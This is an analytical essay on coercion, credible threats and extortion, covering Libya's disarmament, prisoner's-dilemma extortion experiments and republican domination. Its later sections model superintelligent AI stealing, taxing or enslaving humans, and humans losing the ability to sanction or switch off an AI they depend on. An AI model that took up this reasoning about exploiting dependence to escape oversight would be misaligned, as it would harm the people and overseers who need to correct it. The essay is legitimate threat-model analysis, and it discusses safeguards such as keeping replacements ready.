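Libya agreed to give up its nuclear and other forbidden weapons programmes in December 2003, nine months after the invasion of Iraq. Bush later presented the agreement as a result of the war. Pauly accepts that the invasion made American threats more credible, but he finds that Muammar Qaddafi responded by asking for assurances. On Pauly's reading, the threat was as credible in March as in December, but the assurance had changed.

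American and British negotiators kept the talks secret from hawkish American officials and from Israel, because either might have wrecked them. They also showed the Libyans how much they already knew about Libya's purchases from A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network, so that Libya could confess without giving them a new reason to attack. Saddam's capture that December made Qaddafi hesitate until the negotiators spoke to him again by telephone, although American politicians credited it with persuading him. This account relies partly on negotiators who have an interest in crediting their diplomacy, because the fate of Libya's archives is unknown.

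It is debatable whether the air campaign that helped overthrow Qaddafi in 2011 broke the promise of 2003, because it had nothing to do with weapons. But he had given up a weapons programme that might have deterred the campaign. During the crisis, the American diplomat William Burns called Musa Kusa, with whom he had once negotiated, and warned him that the crisis would not end well. "I know," Kusa replied. Pauly takes the reply as a sign that the regime thought war was inevitable, though Kusa may have thought only that Qaddafi would not listen.

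North Korean state media said in 2018 that the United States had coaxed Libya into disarming and then swallowed it up by force. But Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, four years after Qaddafi's fall, so a broken promise to one target evidently doesn't stop every other target from taking the same risk.

Disarmament is a particularly hard demand to combine with an assurance, because the target weakens itself by complying. Suppose the supplier demanded that the town fill in its old wells instead of paying 20. While the wells give the town an alternative worth 25, it will pay at most 75 for its supply. Without them it would pay up to 100, so complying would give the supplier a stronger reason to make further demands.

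### What can make the promise believable

The town can protect itself by paying the extra 20 on delivery. If the supplier then breaks its promise, the town is left with 25 instead of 5, so it expects 50 − 25q from agreeing. If a cut-off is certain after a refusal, the town expects 25 from refusing, so agreeing is never worse, even when q is 1. Payment on delivery also gives the supplier a reason to deliver, as it did when another buyer was waiting.

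Some concessions have to come first. A government that agrees to disarm in return for decades of peace can't wait for those decades to pass before it destroys its weapons. It may still be able to concede in stages and see how the other side behaves. If the town paid its 20 in twelve monthly instalments, it would risk losing less than 2 before finding out that the supplier was cheating. In the 2015 negotiations, Iran got the sanctions over its nuclear programme separated from those over other disputes, so that it could get some relief without settling everything. Small steps help less near the end, when the threatener has few further concessions to lose by breaking its word.

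A third party can also hold what each side has promised, but this is of limited use to the weaker side if the stronger side can put pressure on the third party. In 2023 the United States agreed to release $6 billion of Iranian oil money in exchange for five prisoners, and the money went to Qatar, which was to oversee its use. Iran freed the prisoners. Hamas, a Palestinian group that Iran supported, then attacked Israel before Iran could use any of the money, and the United States persuaded Qatar to freeze the funds again.

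Occasionally the concession makes the threat harder to carry out. In 2016 Turkey threatened to send Syrian refugees into Europe unless the European Union helped pay for them. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* notes that the money would house and feed the refugees in Turkey, which made Turkey less likely to send them to Europe.

Often the best assurance is that the threatener would lose by breaking its promise. Suppose the town has paid 20 in advance to the supplier with another buyer at 35. The supplier would gain 5 this year by selling the water elsewhere. But if the town then refused ever to deal with it again, the supplier would earn 15 a year instead of 30. With δ at 0.9, the lost income is worth 135 now, so the supplier delivers.

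A water supplier that threatens to cut off a town wants to keep the town as a customer, so it has a reason to keep the water running once its demand is met. It has less reason to keep the price where it is, because it would like to charge more next year and can do so without stopping the water if the town will pay. It has a reason to hold back if other towns are watching and would refuse its demands after seeing it break its word. That reason weakens if the supplier expects to need those towns' payments less in the future.

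## How dependants can resist

A dependant can weaken a threat before anyone makes it. It can reduce its losses if the threatener acts, make acting worse for the threatener, or ensure that the threatener would gain nothing from its demand.

### Better alternatives

Suppose the supplier is certain to stop if the town refuses and to deliver if it pays. The town keeps 50 if it pays the extra 20, so it refuses once its alternative is worth more than 50. The supplier still loses 10 by stopping, and the threat is as credible as before. But the harm to the town has fallen from 45 to less than 20, so the town would rather be cut off than pay. If the town puts the chance of a cut-off at only 70 per cent, it will refuse even with an alternative worth 42.

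A poorer alternative still helps if the two sides bargain. Under the equal split used earlier, a supplier that has bound itself to stop gets a price of 60 minus half the value of the town's alternative. The price is 47.5 if the alternative is worth 25, and 40 if it is worth 40. The town saves this money without ever using the alternative, so the saving is easy to overlook. If the town closed an unused reservoir after ten years of reliable supply because it looked like a waste of money, the supplier would regain its leverage.

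### Refusing together

Suppose the supplier serves ten such towns and earns 10 from each. Another buyer will pay 35, but only for one town's share of the water. The supplier gains 5 by cutting off a single town that refuses to pay more.

The towns could agree that if the supplier cuts off any of them, the other nine will buy nothing for a month. The supplier would lose 7.5 from the boycott, so cutting off one town would leave it 2.5 worse off. But each of the nine would lose nearly 4 and would prefer to leave the boycott to the others. Because the towns would lose by carrying out this threat, it needs the same kind of support as the supplier's, such as a binding contract or a reputation among towns that expect to need one another's help later.

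Tobias Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example in which Alice and Bob each have $10,000. Alice demands $1,000 from Bob and threatens to press a button that would wipe out everything he has but cost her $500. Suppose Bob's $10,000 belonged instead to ten people with $1,000 each. If all ten would punish Alice for threatening any one of them, she would have as much to lose as before and less to gain from each victim. If they would not, she could safely threaten them one at a time. She could also threaten all ten at once, but then each might refuse to pay in the hope that the others would.

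A threatener can break up a joint refusal by making its targets compete with one another. Emanuelson and Willer's *External Threat as Coercion* reports experiments in which one player, the coercer, could penalise up to two of five others. Each of the five started every round with ten points and decided how many to hand over. The coercer lost one point for each penalty it imposed.

In one version, the coercer took everything that a penalised player still had. Penalising someone who had paid nothing brought a profit of nine points, so the threat was credible, and the players bid against each other to avoid being penalised. Those who escaped a penalty paid an average of 8.50 points to a computer-simulated coercer, and 8.41 to human coercers in an earlier experiment. If all five players had offered nothing, the simulated coercer would have picked two victims at random, and each player would have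 kept six points a round on average. But any one of them could then have kept nine for certain by offering a single point, which gives players a reason to start bidding.

In another version, a penalty destroyed the player's points, so the coercer lost one point by using it and gained nothing directly. Emanuelson and Willer predicted the payment P by assuming that each side resists an offer more the further it falls short of that side's best outcome, and less the further it lies above what that side would get without agreement. The two settle where their resistance is equal:

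(9 − P)/(P + 1) = P/(10 − P), which gives P = 4.5.

They also tested indirect coercion, in which a third party imposes the penalties and the coercer sells protection from them.

| Average payment, out of 10 | Coercer controls the penalties | Coercer sells protection |
|---|---|---|
| Players compete to avoid penalties | 8.50 (predicted 9) | 8.45 (predicted 9) |
| Players bargain without competing | 5.39 (predicted 4.5) | 4.02 (predicted 5.3) |

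Competition mattered much more than who controlled the penalties. Without competition, coercers who controlled the penalties did better than those who sold protection from an outside danger, which was the opposite of what was predicted. Emanuelson and Willer suggest that the outside danger may have seemed less real to players, or that players hoped to pay the protector less and still escape it. Each figure is based on only seven or eight groups.

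Coercers who lost a point for every penalty they imposed still obtained more than half of what the others had. The players received new points every round, so a coercer could recover the lost point from points the others later handed over, as a supplier can recover its losses after a short stoppage.

### Being useful and hitting back

A town can also give the supplier more to lose. When the supplier had another buyer at 35, the town could keep its water by paying 36. If the town instead offers to maintain the supplier's pumps for as long as the supplier delivers, it spends 3 and saves the supplier 6. Delivering at the old price is then worth 16 to the supplier and selling elsewhere is worth 15, so it delivers, and the town keeps its water for half the extra money. The service protects the town only if it would end with the supply and the supplier couldn't easily get it from someone else.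 Young cichlid helpers had the same problem, since breeding pairs that had little need of help evicted them.

A counterthreat is a harsher way to increase what the threatener loses by carrying out a threat. In a companion essay, *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, Baumann proposes three ratios for judging when extortion is likely to work, and suggests that all three must favour the threatener. The table applies them to Alice's threat, first as it stands and then with Bob having a button of his own. His button would destroy $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, and he is certain to press it if she presses hers. The last column applies the ratios to the supplier's original threat.

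| Ratio | Favours the threat if | Alice and Bob | Bob also has a button | Supplier and town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threatener's gain from success ÷ its loss from carrying out the threat | above 1 | 2 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Target's cost of giving in ÷ its further loss if it refuses and suffers the harm | below 1 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.8 |
| Harm to the target ÷ cost to the threatener | above 1 | 20 | 4.4 | 4.5 |

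Bob's button makes the first ratio unfavourable to Alice. A better alternative for the town raises the second. If that alternative were worth 35, the harm would be 35, and the second ratio would be 20/15, or 1.33. Requiring this ratio to be below 1 is a stricter test for the threatener than the earlier one, because the harm must be more than twice the demand. If a threat passes, the target should prefer to give in even if the threatener is only 50% likely to act.

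The supplier's threat passes all three tests, but it isn't credible in a single encounter. The ratios show whether a threat would be worth making if the threatener could commit to it, but not whether the threatener would carry it out when the time came. *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* leaves open how credibility fits into the scheme. Bob might not press his button either, since he would lose another $1,000 by doing so after Alice had already ruined him. Baumann thinks people find it easier to commit themselves to retaliation than to extortion, but he cites no evidence.

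A society can collectively counter extortion with laws that threaten to punish it. Baumann argues that most agents have reason to support such measures because extortion destroys more value than it creates and they don't know whether they will make threats or receive them. An agent powerful enough to expect to make threats but never receive them lacks that reason.

### A policy of never giving in

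A dependant with no good alternative and no allies may still be able to remove the motive for a threat by being known never to give in. A threatener makes a threat that it would harm itself by carrying out because it hopes the target will give in. If it knows that this target never does, it can expect only to harm itself by carrying out the threat or embarrass itself by dropping it. It therefore makes no threat, and the target keeps what it has without being harmed.

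Some threats will still come, because a threatener may not have heard of the policy or may not believe it. Suppose the town would pay the extra 20 every year without the policy, but with it would lose 45 only in years when the supplier stops. The policy is then worth having if the supplier stops in fewer than 44 per cent of years.

The policy also has to be credible. Once a supplier has bound itself to stop supplying if it isn't paid, a town that is free to choose will pay. The town could bind itself too, with a law that forbids the council to pay more than 30 or a public vow that would be embarrassing to break. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, all the major Western powers signed a commitment not to pay ransoms for kidnapped citizens, but only the United States and Britain have kept to it. Refusing is easier for a government because the captives suffer the worst of the harm.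 Kidnappers may lose little by killing them.

Refusing to pay removes the motive to threaten only when the threatener would lose by acting. The supplier with another buyer at 35 will stop supplying the town whether or not it expects the town to pay, because stopping is profitable. A town that refused to pay more than 30 would end up with 25, when it could have paid 36 and kept 64. The town therefore needs a rule for telling extortion from ordinary bargaining. Baumann suggests comparing the threatened act with a default, which might be what the other party would do if it were simply pursuing its own interests. By that test, the supplier with no other buyer is extorting and the supplier with another buyer is not. The choice of default had little effect on whether a threat was credible, but it matters a great deal to a target that wants to refuse all threats and accept reasonable offers.

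### Racing to commit first

The main objection to such a policy is that a threatener can adopt one too. The supplier could bind itself to cut off any town that refuses, including towns that have sworn never to pay. A town that saw this in time would do better to drop its plan and pay. The table lists the payoffs, with the supplier's first, when each side can either bind itself or stay free.

| | Town stays free to pay | Town binds itself to refuse |
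|---|---|---|
| **Supplier stays free to deliver** | 10, 70 | 10, 70 |
| **Supplier binds itself to stop** | 30, 50 | 0, 25 |

If the town binds itself first and the supplier sees this, the supplier does best not to bind itself, and the old price stays in place. If the supplier binds itself first and the town sees this, the town pays. Each side therefore has reason to commit quickly and to avoid learning what the other has done, since learning of a commitment gives it reason to yield. If both bind themselves before either notices the other's commitment, they reach the worst outcome for both.

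Greater intelligence does not obviously give the threatener the advantage. Baumann considers two parties that can predict each other perfectly. The threatener might leave the target alone because it foresees a refusal, but the target might just as plausibly give in because it foresees that the threatener will commit itself. If only one side can predict the other, the worse predictor may even have the advantage, because the other side can see its commitments and has to adapt to them. This helps a town facing a supplier that can read its intentions, but only if the town really will refuse, because the supplier can also see a bluff.

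Two sides can also fail to agree when both are trying to be fair. If the town has sworn never to pay more than 35 and the supplier never to accept less than 36, they lose a year's supply over a difference of 1. The town can reduce this danger by refusing only often enough to make the demand unprofitable. A supplier that would earn 10 without a threat gets 30 if it demands 20 more and the town pays, and 0 if the town refuses and it stops supplying. If the town pays slightly less than a third of the time, the supplier expects to earn less than 10 from the threat. If the supplier demands only 1 more, the town can pay 90 per cent of the time and still make the demand unprofitable, so small disagreements about fairness seldom end in a cut-off.

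This softer policy has two weaknesses. When the random choice is to refuse, the town has to follow through, even though paying would then be better. And if the supplier might back down after a refusal, any chance of payment makes the demand worth trying.

### Extortion in the prisoner's dilemma

Experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma show how people treat an opponent that can't back down. In each round of this game, two players separately choose to cooperate or defect. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) used a version in which each player earned 30 cents if both cooperated and 10 cents if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 cents and the other player earned nothing.

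In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered that one player can force a fixed relation between the two players' average earnings, whatever the other does. An extortion strategy forces this one:

other player's earnings − 10 = s × (extortioner's earnings − 10),

where s is between 0 and 1. Both sides measure what a player earns above the 10 cents from constant defection. If s is 1/3, the extortioner gains three cents for every cent that the other player gains.

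The strategy needs to remember only the previous round. The strongly extortionate program in the experiment followed these rules:

- It defected in the first round and after any round in which the person had defected.
- After a round in which both had cooperated, it cooperated with a probability of 69 per cent.
- After a round in which it had defected and the person had cooperated, it cooperated with a probability of 54 per cent.

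Against someone who always cooperates, these rules lead the program to cooperate in 7 rounds out of 11 on average. The person then earns about 19 cents a round and the program about 37. If the person always defects, each earns about 10 cents. Always cooperating therefore gains the person about 9 cents a round and the program about 27, so a person who wants only money should cooperate every time and accept the smaller share.

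Sixty students in Germany each played 60 rounds against one of four programs. The experimenters did not tell them how long the game would last or that they were playing a computer. Two programs were extortionate. The other two were "generous", meaning that when earnings fell short of the 30 cents from full cooperation, the program bore more of the shortfall than the person did.

| Program | Program earned per round | People earned per round | People cooperated |
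|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly extortionate (s = 1/3) | 19.2 cents | 12.8 cents | 30% |
| Mildly extortionate (s = 2/3) | 20.8 cents | 16.5 cents | 40% |
| Mildly generous (s = 2/3) | 23.5 cents | 26.0 cents | 65% |
| Strongly generous (s = 1/3) | 23.7 cents | 28.0 cents | 70% |

The extortionate programs earned more than the people they played, but less than the generous programs did. Overall, people cooperated in 34 per cent of rounds against extortion and 68 per cent against generosity. In the last ten rounds, a third of those facing extortion never cooperated. This resistance cost both sides money. Against the strongly extortionate program, a person who cooperated 10 percentage points less often earned about 1.1 cents less per round, and the program earned 2.9 cents less.

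Hilbe and colleagues think many of the students wanted a fair outcome and were punishing the program for denying it. More than half of the students said equality had influenced them. A habit of copying the other player's last move could also explain some of the result. People cooperated 81 per cent of the time after the program had cooperated and 22 per cent after it had defected. Extortionate programs defect more, so anyone with this habit will cooperate less with them.

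### When extortion pays

People resist less if they know resistance can't change anything. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) had 256 students play against the same strongly extortionate and strongly generous strategies, varying the length of the game and whether the students knew they were playing a computer. When students knew this and played 500 rounds, extortion earned 2.94 points a round and generosity 2.26, compared with 3 for constant mutual cooperation. People's cooperation with the extortionate program rose from 56 per cent in the first hundred rounds to 76 per cent in the last hundred.

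Both conditions were necessary. When students knew they were playing a computer, the two strategies earned about the same over 60 rounds, and when they didn't know what they were playing, generosity earned more at either length. One possible explanation is that refusing can discourage a person from further demands but can't change what a fixed program does. The students may also have cared less about unfairness from a machine than from a person, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

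Resistance does not always work on people either. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* describes games between people in which some players could win a €10 bonus for outscoring their partner. The partners of extortionate players often defected, at a cost to themselves, but the extortioners did not become more cooperative. The extortioners would have earned less than generous players without the bonus, but they earned more with it, so their partners' defections did not remove the incentive to extort.

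D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people try to extort one another. They succeeded only in games where extortion could be part of a Nash equilibrium, so that the other player could do no better than accept it. In the other games, cooperation broke down.

Having more potential victims can help or hinder an extortioner. *Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Public Goods Game*, a mathematical analysis, finds that in a game where everyone contributes to a common pot, an extortioner finds it harder to enforce a large advantage as the number of players grows. The extortioner there faces the whole group at once. An extortioner that can deal with its partners separately, and replace them, is in a much stronger position.

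Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016), in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, tested this with 167 students. In each group, one "double player" played a separate prisoner's dilemma with each of two partners. In some groups, the double player could also replace one of them every ten rounds with an idle third partner, who earned nothing. Double players counted as extortioners if they cooperated at least 10 per cent less than their partners but still ensured that those partners earned more by cooperating. Only 1 of 17 did so when replacement was impossible, compared with 13 of 29 when it was possible.

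Those 13 extortioners earned 27.1 cents per interaction, and their partners earned 16.1. The other 16 double players who could replace their partners earned 22.1. The students chose whether to extort, so other differences between them may explain some of the gap between the two groups of double players. But the experimenters assigned the power to replace partners, and it clearly made extortion more common. This agrees with Emerson's view of power, since the double player could find a partner elsewhere and the partners could not. The few partners who resisted an extortioner were soon replaced. In questionnaires afterwards, many replaced players appeared to regret their early play.

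## When a powerful agent can take instead of threatening

A threatener demands that its target do something, such as pay more or disarm, but a strong enough party may not need the target's cooperation. Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, distinguishes coercion, which makes someone hand a thing over, from brute force, which takes it. Someone who uses force has to overcome the other side's strength but can ignore its wishes, so force also works on things that have no wishes, such as weeds and floods. Coercion requires knowing what the other side values and fears, and leaving it a way to avoid the harm.

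Force can accomplish only what needs no help from the victim. A policeman who knocks a man out has to carry him to jail. With what Schelling calls a "come-along" hold, which hurts only while the man resists, the policeman can make him walk there. An army can seize land, metal or money, but not effort, skill, consent or next year's harvest, because these don't exist until somebody supplies them.

Genghis Khan used both methods. Early in his career he exterminated the peoples he defeated because he believed they would always be a danger to him. Later he kept captives alive and used them to discourage resistance. He forced them, including women, children and old men, to march in front of his army, so that anyone who resisted would kill the captives first.

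### How capability changes the choice

Suppose the town keeps 60 in a vault and the supplier wants it. The supplier can get at most 45 by threatening a cut-off, because that is all the town would lose from one. The supplier could also raid the vault, at some cost in wages, damage and lost trade.

| Cost of the raid | Supplier's gain from raiding | Most it can get by threatening a cut-off |
|---|---|---|
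| 50 | 10 | 45 |
| 20 | 40 | 45 |
| 5 | 55 | 45 |

A more capable supplier loses less when it raids, and once it would lose less than 15, it does better by raiding than by threatening a cut-off. It could also threaten to raid. If a raid would lose it 5, the town should believe this threat, because the supplier would still gain 55 by carrying it out. The town might hand over 57 to keep the last 3, which would leave the supplier only 2 better off than if it had raided without warning. As the loss from raiding falls, the threat to raid becomes more credible, but the supplier gains less by threatening first.

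The result is different if the supplier wants 60 worth of repairs from the town's engineers. A raid brings it no repairs, however little the raid costs. Let v be the value of what the supplier wants, e the share of it that needs the town's cooperation, and F the cost of force. If a threat would bring a payment D with probability p, and a failed threat costs nothing, taking is better when

(1 − e)v − F > pD.

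Greater capability lowers F, and it can also lower e if the supplier learns to build machines that do the engineers' work. It may raise p by making threats more believable, but a threat can't get the supplier more than the target can give. The supplier therefore does better by taking anything it can carry away than by threatening for it, once force requires few enough resources.

### Obedience without threats

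People may also obey a powerful agent that neither takes anything nor makes a threat. Frank Lovett and Philip Pettit are among the philosophers who revive ideas of freedom from the Roman republic. In *Neorepublicanism*, they hold that people are free only if nobody has arbitrary power over them. Power is arbitrary, roughly, when neither rules nor the people under it control how its holder uses it.

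The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives the example of a slave who learns to read his master's moods and keep him pleased, so the master interferes with him less and less. The slave would be growing freer if freedom meant only that nobody interferes. Republicans say that he is only getting better at living under a master, and that a kinder master would not free him either. The remedy is to reduce the master's power or the slave's dependence.

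The earlier comparison of two risks shows how much a dependant might do without being asked. Suppose the town thinks an annoyed supplier has a 10 per cent chance of cutting it off, and a contented one only 2 per cent. A cut-off would cost the town 45, so it would spend up to 3.6 a year on keeping the supplier contented. The supplier has made no threat, so it doesn't have to prove its resolve. It has also made no demand, so the town has to guess what would please it.

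This effect depends on what the dependants expect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* describes an employee who does whatever his boss tells him because he has seen the boss fire other people, although the boss has never threatened him. The political scientist Ian Shapiro points out that Senator Joseph McCarthy had the same power over right-wing and left-wing Americans in the 1950s, but left-wing Americans had far more reason to fear him. Shapiro uses the case to argue that the capacity to interfere does not by itself amount to domination. Either way, the case suggests that unused power mainly changes the behaviour of people who think it might be used on them.

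Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies the republican view to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Many researchers hope to make such an AI care about human welfare. Sparrow replies that even a benevolent AI would dominate people if it could harm them whenever it chose. People would have a strong incentive to pander to it, much as cats and dogs try to please their owners.

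Sparrow argues that this objection applies even to an AI designed never to want to harm people. They would still be unfree unless the AI were unable to act against their interests, and he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. According to Charles Sturt University's *Super-AI*, the philosopher Luck disagrees, and thinks that rule by a super-AI need not leave people less free as long as the AI tries to give them as much freedom as possible.

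Sparrow makes a claim about freedom and also predicts that people will pander to the AI. The prediction assumes that people are uncertain whether the AI will hurt them. If they were certain that it never would, whatever they did, they would have no reason to pander to it. Sparrow expects them to keep worrying that it might.

### An AI that would rather steal

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, considers an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants resources for some purpose of its own, such as making paperclips. People own the zinc it needs, which it can buy or steal. Thompson presents four versions of the model, each meant to leave people in a weaker position than the last. In every version, the AI takes or pays for what it needs instead of threatening anyone, and any threats come from people.

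In the first version, people can still punish the AI, for example by fining it, limiting its electricity and computing power, or cutting off its internet access. The AI moves first. If it steals, people lose H unless they respond. If they respond, they get the zinc back and punish the AI, but lose C in total. The AI's first choice is to steal unpunished, its second is to buy, and its last is to steal and be punished.

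Once the AI has stolen the zinc, people will punish it only if the sanction would cost them less than the theft (C < H). If the theft would cost them 60 and the sanction 30, the AI expects punishment and buys the zinc instead. If the sanction would cost them 70, they would accept the theft, so the AI steals. The execution cost of the sanction is C − H, which is negative when the sanction is credible. The humans' threat is then a warning in Schelling's sense.

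The sanction can leave people better off only because it recovers the zinc. If they could punish the AI but not get back what it had taken, they would lose 90 instead of 60, and in a single encounter they would have no reason to punish it. If punishing the AI means losing 30 on top of whatever they fail to recover, they benefit only by recovering more than half of the 60. Thompson's result therefore applies better to stolen metal than to stolen secrets or irreparable damage.

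### What dependence does to sanctions

People may also need the AI that they would be punishing. Thompson doesn't include this cost, but it is easy to add. Suppose the AI helps to run hospitals and power grids, and people would lose L if a sanction interrupted that work. They will then punish a theft only if

C + L < H.

| Loss from interrupting the AI's services (L) | Full cost of the sanction, with C at 30 | Response to a theft of 60 |
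|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | Punish |
| 20 | 50 | Punish |
| 40 | 70 | Accept the theft |

An AI that knew these costs could also choose how much to steal, taking nearly 30 without provoking a sanction when L is 0 and nearly 70 when L is 40. It doesn't have to threaten to withdraw its services, because people would interrupt those services themselves if they limited its electricity or switched it off. The town protected itself from the supplier in a similar way when it offered to maintain the pumps.

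An AI may create this dependence as it gains power. Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, points out that a new AI would begin with no ability to take resources from others. It would have to gather enough resources from weaker humans before it could take any from strong ones. Philosophers usually suppose it would do this by persuading people or trading services with them. If it traded services, its customers would come to depend on it as it became harder to punish.

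Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, also describe how people could lose control as their dependence on AI accumulates, without any single decisive event. They add that people can hand tasks to AI systems without losing control if they keep effective decision rights, institutions that can revise the arrangement, and the option of replacing the systems.

Being able to replace the AI directly changes the inequality. If a second system could take over all but 5 of the 40 that people would lose, the sanction would leave them 35 worse off, and they would punish the theft after all. The replacement has to be ready before the dispute, like the town's unused reservoir. People could also limit the AI's electricity for a day at a time, interrupting its services only briefly. This works if repeated short interruptions hurt the AI enough and it can't use the pauses to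 make itself harder to punish.

### Leaving for a rival

In Thompson's second version, the AI is too strong to punish, but other AIs nearby are just as strong. If the local AI steals everything, people can move some of their zinc production to a rival's territory. The local AI may therefore prefer to skim, which means taking little enough that people stay.

People threaten to leave for good if the AI steals everything. They lose H in the period of the theft whatever they do next. After that, they would lose H each period if they stayed, or f if they lived under a rival. The threat is credible if f is no greater than H, meaning that the rival takes no more than the local AI would. Thompson suggests that a rival might take less because, for example, it needs less zinc or is more benevolent.

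This calculation assumes that moving is free. If it isn't, and H is 60, f is 50 and δ is 0.9, leaving saves people 10 in every later period, which is worth 90 now, so they leave only if moving costs less than 90. Dependence also gives people a reason to stay. If the local AI provides services worth 15 a period that the rival can't match, people would lose 65 a period by leaving and only 60 by staying, so they stay.

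This threat is stronger in one respect than the towns' boycott of their supplier, because anyone who would be better off under the rival has a reason to go even if no one else does, whereas each town wanted to leave the boycott to the others. But the threat works only if the local AI can't stop people from going. An AI that can take their zinc at will could presumably also close the roads, and they can't take unmined ore with them.

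### Taxing instead of stealing

In the third version, a single AI dominates and people have nowhere else to go. The AI can still lose by taking everything, because people who expect to keep nothing have little reason to go on producing. Thompson borrows this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a secure ruler has an interest in his subjects' prosperity because he lives on a share of it.

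Let S be what the AI gets by taking everything in the first period, and s what it gets in each later period from people who now produce little. Let T be what it can take in every period while leaving people enough reason to work. Thompson calls this taxing, although people get nothing in return. If the AI always taxes, its income is worth

T + δT + δ²T + … = T/(1 − δ).

If it steals, its income is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). It prefers taxing if

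T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives T ≥ S − δS + δs, which rearranges to

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The right-hand side is what the AI gains today by stealing instead of taxing. The left-hand side is the fall in what it could seize next period, discounted to today. The same condition determines whether an AI with rivals skims or steals, but in that case s is low because people have left.

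Take S = 100, T = 40 and s = 10. The condition becomes 90δ ≥ 60, so δ must be at least 0.67.

| δ | Value of taxing | Value of stealing | AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 100 | 115 | Steal |
| 0.67 (two-thirds) | 120 | 120 | Either |
| 0.8 | 200 | 140 | Tax |

People make no threat in this version. Production falls after a theft because nobody gains by working, and the AI needs only to predict that. Thompson suggests that the AI could even gain by binding itself to a fixed tax, because people who trust the limit will produce more.

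Thompson also accepts that the AI might enslave people. A patient slave owner would still feed, educate and provide medical care to its slaves if this increased what they produced over time. But slavery also allows the AI to make threats. Once it has taken everything, people have no reason to produce zinc unless the AI gives them one, which it could do by punishing anyone who misses a quota. Such punishments may use few of its resources, and it can repeat them. If they raised s from 10 to 25, the AI would prefer taxing only if δ were at least 0.8. The AI in Thompson's model can steal but can't coerce, so his condition may overstate how safe people would be.

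### Payment in advance

In Thompson's last version, which he calls the bleakest, the AI is too strong to punish and has only one chance to take anything, perhaps because many AIs have weak claims to the same zinc. It therefore has no reason to protect future production.

This time people move first. If they produce a large surplus, the AI steals it. If they produce only what they need to live, the AI has three choices:

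- It can steal the little they have.
- It can leave them alone and use its effort elsewhere, which is worth I to it. Thompson assumes that this is better than stealing so little.
- It can pay them now for zinc that they will produce later. Buying zinc is worth E to the AI, but because it has to wait, the trade is worth only βE, where β is the discount for the delay.

The AI pays in advance if βE is at least I, or

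β ≥ I/E.

If E is 50 and I is 30, the AI's patience, β, must be at least 0.6. A less patient AI ignores people, who then live on what little they produce.

The humans threaten to produce no surplus unless the AI pays first. The threat is credible because, without that payment, they would lose any surplus they produced, so they do better by producing none. Each producer has this reason even without an agreement with the others. Thompson takes the idea from the economist Peter Leeson's work on bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

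Judging by the payoffs, people do surprisingly well when the AI pays in advance. They receive the full value of the trade, while people who are taxed only lose something. This seems to conflict with Thompson's statement that people are worse off with advance payment than under a taxing AI. The payoffs probably also make advance payment look too favourable to people, because the trade is hard to protect from both sides.

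Suppose the AI gives people food worth 40, and producing the zinc they promised in return takes work that would leave them 15 worse off. Once they have eaten the food, the AI can seize only 5 from them. They would rather break their promise and lose 5 than work and lose 15. The AI can foresee this, so it doesn't give them the food. Thompson avoids the problem by leaving out the burden of the work. Here people would gain if the AI could threaten a harsher punishment, because it would then believe their promise.

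If the AI paid people with machines instead of food, it would have something to seize if they broke their promise. But it could also seize the machines after people had delivered the zinc, and people who expected that would not work in exchange for machines.

The AI might also refuse to pay people and threaten to punish them unless they produce a surplus. Thompson doesn't give it this option. In a single encounter, the threat would fail if the AI lost anything by punishing people, as Shavell and Spier found. If it lost nothing, or if other producers were watching, people might have to work without pay.

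### How patient would the AI be?

Thompson concludes that people suffer the worst outcome only if they can't impose sanctions, can't leave, and face an impatient AI. He expects a superintelligence to be patient because it could keep backup copies and so would have no natural lifespan.

Even a long-lived AI that cares about the future can have a low δ if it may be displaced before it collects the taxes. Suppose it values income next period at 95 per cent of income now, but sees a 40 per cent chance that a rival or a newer system will displace it before then. Its effective δ is 0.95 × 0.6, or 0.57. This is below the threshold of 0.67, so the AI steals.

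Patience gives the AI a reason to protect the people it taxes, but it can also lead the AI to replace them with a better source of income. Suppose the AI could spend 200 once on machines that replace human workers and raise its income from 40 to 60 in every later period. At a δ of 0.9, the extra income is worth 180, less than the machines cost, so the AI keeps taxing people. At 0.95, it is worth 380, so the AI buys the machines.

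### Does it need what people produce?

People would also be in danger from an AI that had no use for their work. Thompson argues that even an AI better than people at everything would value their output, because of comparative advantage. If the AI could spend an hour either producing a little zinc or designing a valuable new machine, it would do better to design the machine and leave the zinc to people.

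This gives the AI a reason to let people work, but not necessarily to let them keep the land, energy and materials they use. It might get more by taking these and running its own machines on them. The later income s would then come mostly from the machines.

| AI's income per period after taking everything (s) | Lowest δ at which it prefers taxing, with S = 100 and T = 40 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 |
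| 25 | 0.80 |
| 35 | 0.92 |
| 40 or more | None |

Once s reaches T, no amount of patience protects people. Greater capability makes theft easier, and it probably also raises s, because a more capable AI can make better use of what it takes. The conditions that Thompson calls surprisingly weak are weak only while people produce more for the AI than it could produce with their resources.

He briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them through a side effect, such as pollution. People might pay it to do less damage, and the worse the damage, the more they would be willing to pay. But the AI would have a reason to accept only if they offered something it wants, can't make more cheaply for itself, and can't take.

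## Bargaining with an AI that needs humans less and less

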